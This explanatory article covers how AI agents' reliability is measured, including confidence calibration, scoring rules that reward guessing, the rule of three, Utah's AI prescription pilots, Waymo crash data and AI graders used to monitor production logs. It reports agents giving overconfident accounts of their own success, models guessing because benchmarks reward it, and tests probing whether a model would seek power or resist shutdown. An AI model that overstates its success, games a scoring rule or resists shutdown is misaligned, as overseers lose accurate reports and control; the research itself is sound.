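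For two of the models, the researchers compared stated confidence with token probabilities and with agreement across eight runs. Once the agents had finished, stated confidence had an average discrimination of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best measure of agreement scored 82%, and the best measure based on token probabilities scored 75%. Measuring agreement takes eight times as much computation and can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats on every run. In a test on all five models, trained classifiers that combined stated confidence with token probabilities did no better than stated confidence alone.

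### Why good calibration isn't enough

As the example of the code-reviewing agent showed, a well-calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. When researchers have grouped *N* answers by confidence,

calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − share right|,

where *n* is the number of answers in the group. To measure discrimination, they compare every right answer with every wrong one. With *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones,

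discrimination = Σ *s* / (*R* × *W*),

where *s* is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this AUROC and usually write 0.5 instead of 50%.

The mean squared error, or Brier score, reflects both properties:

mean squared error = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)².

Here *c* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Each of the imaginary agents in this table gets 70 of 100 tasks right:

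| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 50% | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 tasks (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 79% | 0.15 |
| 99% on the same 60 tasks, 80% on the other 40 | 21 points | 79% | 0.22 |

The agent that reports 99% or 80% is badly overconfident, but more useful than the one that always reports 70%. Someone with a record of the overconfident agent's results could read "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 40%, which would remove the calibration error. This is called recalibration, and it can't distinguish between tasks that all have the same score.

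These two agents have nearly the same mean squared error. Rabanser and colleagues subtract that error from 1 to get their overall predictability score, so the score alone doesn't show whether an agent is less confident on the tasks it fails.

### Calibration has improved more than discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues asked each of their 15 agents to rate its confidence after every task. Recent models, especially the Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, or how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench, the airline test, but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

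Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the project, treats the improvement in calibration as evidence that developers can make agents more reliable by aiming for it. But calibration can improve just because an agent gets more tasks right. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 40 points if it succeeds half the time and 5 points if it succeeds 85% of the time, though it is no better at recognising its failures in the second case.

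The discrimination results on τ-bench are uncertain because good agents have few failures to compare with their successes. An agent that solves 80% of the 26 tasks fails on only about five. GAIA has 165 tasks, so the evidence that discrimination has not improved is stronger there.

### Agents usually expect to succeed

Agents can be very overconfident on tasks they usually fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. It could read files but not run code.

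| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code did not clearly help. Discrimination was 53% to 64% before the attempt and 51% to 58% afterwards, but with 100 tasks per model these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewing agent from what makes the task hard.

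Telling the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes revealed a mistake. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a fix that added a field to a list. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered estimates about as much for good code (11 points) as for bad code (12 points), which improved calibration but didn't help identify the bad code.

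Estimates also fell during the attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through. But it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would also have ended attempts that were going to succeed.

Overconfidence also affects which tasks a model chooses to attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success.

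Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at predicting which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning so that they couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances, which may have made their estimates worse than in normal use.

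Newer open models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. Their overestimates ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

Agents doing web research recognised their failures much better, but only once they had finished. Across the five models Li and colleagues tested, average discrimination was 60% halfway through a task and 85% at the end. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence halfway through may refer to a plan they later drop. They were still overconfident at the end, with an average confidence of 65% and a success rate of 31%.

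The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study may have done worse because they couldn't run the code. When Li and colleagues tested three models on command-line tasks, where the agent sees the result of each command, discrimination at the end of the task was 79% to 87%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but agents probably judge their work better when they have seen whether it runs.

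### Recognising hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent may be able to tell which tasks are hard for it but not which of its attempts at a task will fail. This affects how its user should respond to low confidence. If the task is beyond the agent, a person needs to take over, but if only this attempt has gone wrong, the agent can try again.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at each step of a task, and rewarded it when that confidence matched the final outcome. In simulations of household chores, text adventures and online shopping, discrimination (how well the model's confidence separated successes from failures) rose from 46–58% to 68–85%.

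The step number and the length of the model's output explain part of the gain. A predictor that used only these two factors, and not the model's stated confidence, scored 79% to 86%. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained model still scored 63% to 81%, while the untrained model scored close to chance.

In a second experiment, the model learned from its own attempts at the household tasks. It got better at predicting from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This kind of self-assessment could help the airline with its steady agent, which always fails on partner tickets, but would be little use with the erratic agent, which is equally likely to fail on every request.

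A model can also learn which questions are hard without learning anything about itself. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The model chose which questions to decline no better than a rule based on how often other models answered them correctly. In a single run with a different model, training on that model's own results worked better than training on another model's, so some models may learn more about their own weaknesses.

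### Why guessing pays

Models may guess too often partly because benchmarks reward it. If a benchmark gives no points for "I don't know" and deducts none for wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

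Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40. These are its expected scores, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know":

| Penalty for an error | Model guesses | Model declines the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model that guesses can rank above one that doesn't, even if the first makes 30 errors and the second makes none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

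Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with their remedy from the first section, a scoring rule under which each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but Kalai and colleagues report that all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

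The researchers also tried having each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high rank on an ordinary leaderboard would have a reason not to use it. When the questions stated the penalties, the same method raised every model's score.

However, telling a model the scoring rule may not be enough. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the penalty for errors.

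Moon's result doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because Kalai and colleagues want developers to choose and improve models using the new scoring, and the larger models they tested did respond to the penalties. But a penalty can't make a model able to estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar scoring rule. The argument about incentives also shows only that guessing raises a model's score under current scoring, not how much guessing would stop under a better system.

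### Choosing a confidence cut-off

A company can use confidence scores by accepting answers above a cut-off and sending the rest to a person. A higher cut-off usually means fewer errors among the accepted answers but more work for people. Li and colleagues report how well different cut-offs detected failures in finished web research, and those results imply roughly the following:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Share of answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
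|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 62% |
| 80% | 70% | 48% |
| 90% | 46% | 32% |

Even when the agents stated at least 90% confidence, about a third of their answers were wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, none of these confidence cut-offs is strict enough for the answers that pass it to do more good than harm.

An agent can also start again when its confidence score is low. Li and colleagues found that restarting whenever the final confidence was below 90% produced more right answers than stopping to rethink when confidence fell partway through, and took a similar number of steps.

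Recalibration makes a confidence cut-off reflect the actual chance that an answer is right, but a high cut-off may leave very few answers to accept. Moon had small models judge whether their own answers were correct, then used known results to convert those judgements into probabilities. With a 50% cut-off, the system accepted 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. At 75%, it accepted 17%, with 82% right. At 90%, it accepted 4%, with 89% right. The models could answer about 47% of the questions correctly, so the 90% cut-off rejected more than nine in ten of their right answers.

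A cut-off set on one kind of task may also fail on another, because the same score can correspond to different success rates. Suppose a model's answers that score 90% are right nine times in ten when the question is about a famous person, but only six times in ten when the person is obscure. A company that tested the cut-off only on questions about famous people would accept far more errors about obscure people than it expected.

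Moon found this problem after setting the conversion on one collection of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applying it to another, PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects. With a 75% cut-off, the system accepted 29% of answers, but fewer than three quarters of them were right, so declining every question would have scored higher. When Moon swapped the collections, the system was too cautious.

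A company therefore needs to set the cut-off using examples with known right answers, drawn from the work it plans to give the system. For OLMo 3 7B, 100 such examples were too few, and the system did worse than it would have by declining everything. With 200, it did slightly better.

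## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

A confidence cut-off can reduce the number of errors a company accepts, but the company still has to find out how many remain. The rarer they are, the more trials this takes. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every task, independently of the others. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

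(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work, which would take about 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate.

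A few failures don't make the method useless, but they raise the number of trials:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

### When a clean record is misleading

Running the same task many times adds less evidence than running many different tasks. An agent that passed all 26 of the corrected τ-bench airline tasks five times each would have 130 clean runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 2.3%. But if its failures depend entirely on the task, it has passed only 26 independent trials, and the limit is about 11%.

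Related failures also make it unreliable to multiply two agents' failure rates. If one agent makes a serious mistake once in 100 tasks, and a second agent checking its work misses one mistake in 100, multiplying the rates gives one uncaught mistake in 10,000 tasks. Pan and colleagues warn against this calculation, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

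The count of trials also has to start again, at least in part, when the system changes. A company that gives an agent 100 tasks a day needs a month without failures to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the developer updates the model every three weeks, the company will never have enough results from a single version.

If reviewers catch only half of all failures, a clean record shows only that detected failures are rare, and the upper limit on the true failure rate is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If reviewers never notice a certain kind of failure, no number of clean trials sets a limit on how often it happens.

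Finally, the test cases may differ from the ones the system meets in use. Suppose an agent passes all 3,000 cases in a test, but only 1% of them, or 30, are awkward. With only 30 passes on awkward cases, the agent could still fail on about 10% of them. If a fifth of the cases in real use are awkward, the overall failure rate could be about 2%, twenty times the limit suggested by the 3,000 passes.

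### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

Since 5 October 2026, Utah has let Nolla Health's AI system issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system picks a treatment from a fixed list of creams and other skin products. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the system has issued them. After that, physicians check a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect.

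If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three would limit the rate of detectable error to about 3%. A clean record for all 500 would bring the limit down to 0.6%. (The second stage may cover a further 500 patients rather than 400, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, which would make the limit 0.5%.)

A clean record is unlikely, however. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is below 2%. Some disagreements may not be errors, since two dermatologists can also prefer different creams.

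The company may move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state gives written approval. If the agreement target means at most five disagreements in 100 patients, a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss it about 20% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would still meet it about 6% of the time.

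The target for adverse events is less informative in the first stage, even though it sounds stricter. Seeing no serious events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The result also depends on both the AI and the physicians, because a dangerous prescription would harm nobody if a physician stopped it.

The limits leave out any error that the reviewing physician can't see. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the physician may approve the unsuitable cream that the AI chose. The limits also count all errors equally, whether the result is a useless cream or a severe reaction. And they apply only to patients like those in the pilot. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to include patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring prescriptions for birth control. Results from adults with acne would be weak evidence of the AI's reliability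 in either case.

Fadul also mentioned more than 10,000 cases the company had tested beforehand. That many cases without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%, but with 96% agreement, about 400 of them would be disagreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) explicitly withholds any endorsement of the system and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service.

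Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, covers more patients but also more kinds of cases. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Finding no errors for all 1,250 patients would put an upper limit of 0.24% on the overall error rate. But the system can renew 192 drugs, so if each patient renewed one, each drug would have six or seven patients on average. For a drug with seven error-free renewals, the error rate could be as high as 35%.

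### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for self-driving cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars about 14 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

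Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes many more miles. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths, then over 10 billion miles they would cause about 80, compared with about 100 for human drivers. A count of 80 typically varies by about nine through chance, so even 10 billion miles is barely enough to establish the difference. Establishing a 5% improvement would take about 16 times as many miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the cars would need to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which is too many to prove their safety by test-driving before they go on sale.

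Less serious crashes are much more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 7.1 million miles in which cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. Paddock's 2016 claim that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability, reported in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*, was right for deaths but too pessimistic for less serious crashes.

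Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock treat the miles as the only evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system safety mailing list, argues that engineers have reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road, and that safe miles add to them. Suppose a system either never fails or fails once in 1,000 trials. Someone who starts out 50% sure that it never fails will be 95% sure after 3,000 trials without a failure, but someone who starts out 10% sure will be only 69% sure. The 95% limit therefore doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the system is safe. The researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

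### Waymo's record

The clearest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in four cities between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports this as 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, random variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

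Choosing a fair baseline was difficult because, for most of the period, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside on a kerb, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. The IIHS researchers therefore read the reports and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars were serious enough for a person to have called the police. Even if twice as many of Waymo's crashes had qualified, its rate would still have been 37% below that of human drivers.

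The average also hides large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was 4% higher.

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The largest reduction, 96% according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims are a different check because they don't depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of claims that used two baselines. Waymo has the most miles, in an update that runs through June 2026.

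| Evidence | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Drivers in the same cities | 68% in crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of newer cars with driver assistance | 86% in property damage claims, 90% in injury claims |
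| Waymo | Over 270 million | Drivers in five cities | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injuries |

Comparing Waymo with newer cars makes little difference. But all these baselines include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, rested person gains less from taking a Waymo than the averages suggest.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But the mileage is too low to show a similar reduction in deaths. Even if the cars had driven 270 million miles without a death, the rule of three would allow a death rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the average for US roads. Waymo also updated its software and entered new cities during that time, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the cars it runs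 now.

### Testing where failures are likely

A developer can learn more from the same number of trials by choosing cases on which the system is likely to fail. Engineers do this with machines in accelerated testing, running them hotter or harder than normal so that they break sooner. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest heavier use, deliberately misleading or faulty inputs, and harsher surroundings.

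Suppose an airline's agent can make a disastrous mistake only when a customer has two bookings under the same name, which happens in 1% of requests. If the agent handles 3,000 of these double-booking requests correctly, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 in 1,000, so its overall rate of disastrous mistakes is probably below 1 in 100,000. Showing the same thing with randomly chosen requests would take 300,000 requests without a disastrous mistake.

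Testing only the dangerous cases takes fewer trials, but it works only if the testers know which cases are dangerous. If the agent also makes the mistake in one ordinary request in 10,000, the true failure rate is at least ten times the limit inferred from the test, and the test would never detect it. This is a serious risk for language models because of their "jagged frontier", meaning that they can fail at some tasks that look as easy as ones they do well.

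Developers can also use software to search for inputs that make a model fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it tries the wrong inputs.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate how a model will behave over far more requests than anyone has tested. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it on another attempt. Two models that each refuse all 1,000 test requests could therefore have very different risks. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound, about 300 failures in 100,000 uses.

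The researchers first measure each request's probability of producing the bad answer, either from the model's token probabilities or by asking many times. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extend the pattern to larger numbers of requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the failure probability that only one request in *n* reaches, their method assumes that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

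where they estimate *C* and *k* from the ten requests. Each tenfold increase in *n* then shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. It should halve again to 2 for the worst request in 10,000, which would fail once in 100 attempts, and to 1 for the worst in 100,000, which would fail once in ten.

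Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, but the large errors mostly involved very small probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole set of requests.

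In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many ways. So they ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any answer containing a key word. In that test, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method also worked fairly well when no one was trying to misuse the model. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of job descriptions, such as medical or sales assistant, followed by multiple-choice questions that tested whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. When no job description in the test sample made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by an average of 14 percentage points. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it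 does when it can act freely.

All these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the test requests, which may not be true if attackers adapt or users find new uses for a model. The ten highest probabilities can also vary a lot from one test sample to another. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of requests they had tested, whereas companies may handle billions of requests.

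Measuring small probabilities also takes many trials. The researchers asked each question 100 or 500 times in the Haiku test, but a request that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of never succeeding in 500. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast while a model is in use, to check whether the original test sample was a good guide to real requests.

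## What can records of actual use show?

An AI system in use handles far more tasks than any tester could write, and they are tasks that people want done. But nobody knows the right answer to most of what users ask, so companies have to estimate the failure rate from indirect signs. Each kind of sign leaves out certain failures.

### Ratings and undone work

The easiest evidence to collect is the feedback users give the company by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or by typing that an answer is wrong. This feedback covers only errors that users notice and choose to report. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Users notice 30 of the errors and press thumbs-down for six of those. They press thumbs-up for 2%, or about 19, of the 970 answers in which they noticed no error. The six thumbs-down ratings equal 0.6% of the number of answers and 24% of all ratings, while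 the true error rate is 10%.

Many errors go unnoticed because few people check. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Ratings are better at revealing a sudden change, as long as users remain equally likely to notice problems and complain about them. Claude's users, for example, noticed the faults of August 2025 before Anthropic's benchmarks revealed them. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies connected to a startup accelerator. Three relied entirely on user feedback after release, and 17 reported low confidence because they had no reliable way to evaluate their products.

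A company can also record what people do with an agent's work, such as whether a programmer keeps the code or a customer comes back with the same complaint. Users don't have to do anything extra, so these records can cover nearly every task. But people sometimes keep bad work because they missed an error, or discard good work because they changed their minds. If people keep 80 of 100 drafts, including 12 with errors, and discard the other 20, including 5 that were fine, the acceptance rate is 80% but the agent's success rate is only 73%. A company that counts only same-day reversals will also overestimate the agent's reliability, because a programmer may accept code and have to remove it a month later.

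### Experts who check a sample

Experts can find errors that users overlook. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four AI assistants, in 14 languages. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from the public's own searches. The broadcasters then had 271 journalists rate the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

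Of the 2,709 answers to these questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, meaning for example an inaccuracy that could materially mislead the reader. The assistants differed in what they got wrong:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sources | Facts | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
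| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

The 45% doesn't mean that nearly half of the answers were false. Gemini did worst overall because its sources were often missing or didn't support its claims, but it had the fewest significant factual problems. (The journalists rated direct quotations separately, and Gemini was the worst at reproducing those.)

Several features of the audit could have affected these figures. Every question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which most people wouldn't add and which may have made sourcing harder. The journalists worked for organisations that want tighter control over how AI companies use their content. Project teams checked every significant problem the journalists reported, which removes false alarms but does little to find problems the journalists missed.

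With only 30 questions, the results also depend heavily on which questions were chosen. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. Among the answers BBC journalists rated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. Part of the improvement may come from easier questions. The broadcasters had to choose the second set further ahead, so it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

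Nobody appears to have repeated the audit in 2026, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July. Those figures are for models that are now out of date, such as GPT-4o.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer audit, examines whether chatbots' answers stay the same. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and staff rated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

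Both audits used questions the auditors chose. An audit of a company's own logs would cover what its users ask, but experts can't always tell what a user wanted, and they can read only a tiny share of the conversations.

### AI graders and how to correct them

To cover more conversations, companies have an AI model read the logs and flag apparent failures. The share it flags is usually not the true failure rate, because the grader makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of successes it correctly leaves alone. If *r* is the true failure rate,

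flagged rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of 100,000 conversations. The estimated failure rate is (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or 3.9%. Of the 6,000 flagged conversations, about 3,100 are real failures and 2,900 are false alarms, and the grader has missed about 800 other failures.

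The correction also affects comparisons between models. If the same grader flags 4% of a newer model's conversations, the flagged rate falls by a third, but the corrected rate falls by two thirds, from 3.9% to 1.3%.

When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated failure rate when the grader flags 6% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 6.3% |

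A company can't guess the specificity this precisely, so people have to label a random sample of conversations and compare their labels with the grader's. With 200 successful conversations in the sample, the margin of error on a specificity of 97% is more than two percentage points, which covers almost the whole table. With 1,000, it is about one point. The sample has to include conversations that the grader didn't flag, so that people can find the failures it missed. People also have to label new samples over time, since a grader may be worse at recognising a new model's mistakes.

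In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general method called prediction-powered inference. To estimate a failure rate, it starts with the share of all conversations that the grader flags, then corrects it by the average difference between the human labels and the grader's in the sample. If people find failures in 4.1% of the sample and the grader flags 6.2% of it, the method subtracts 2.1 points from the 6% the grader flags overall. It also works for average scores and many other statistics, and it gives a confidence interval.

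But a weak grader saves little human work. With the error rates above, the basic version of the method is hardly more precise than the human labels alone. A later version, which gives a weak grader less weight, would give about the same precision as 65% more human labels.

### How companies check their agents

Many teams combine AI graders with human reviewers. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed people working on 86 others that were in use or on trial. Among the 31 who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people checking the output, 52% used AI graders and 42% used fixed rules. In the interviews, every team with an AI grader also had human reviewers. The grader gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers along with a random sample of the high-scoring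 ones. The random sample lets a team estimate how many failures the grader misses.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and depended on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Some had to wait a long time to learn about errors. One agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers, and its developers learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

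The study describes practice in 2025 among teams willing to talk, many of them from the researchers' professional networks. Records from such teams also reflect the restrictions on an agent as well as its own reliability. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and some could only read data or suggest actions. A low rate of harm under these restrictions is weak evidence that the agent would be safe without them.

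### How often does Claude succeed?

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used Claude to assess whether Claude had completed the task in each of a million conversations from its app and a million exchanges from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. Claude rated 67% of the app conversations and 49% of the API exchanges as successful. Within the app, the figure was 78% for managing everyday life and 61% for software development.

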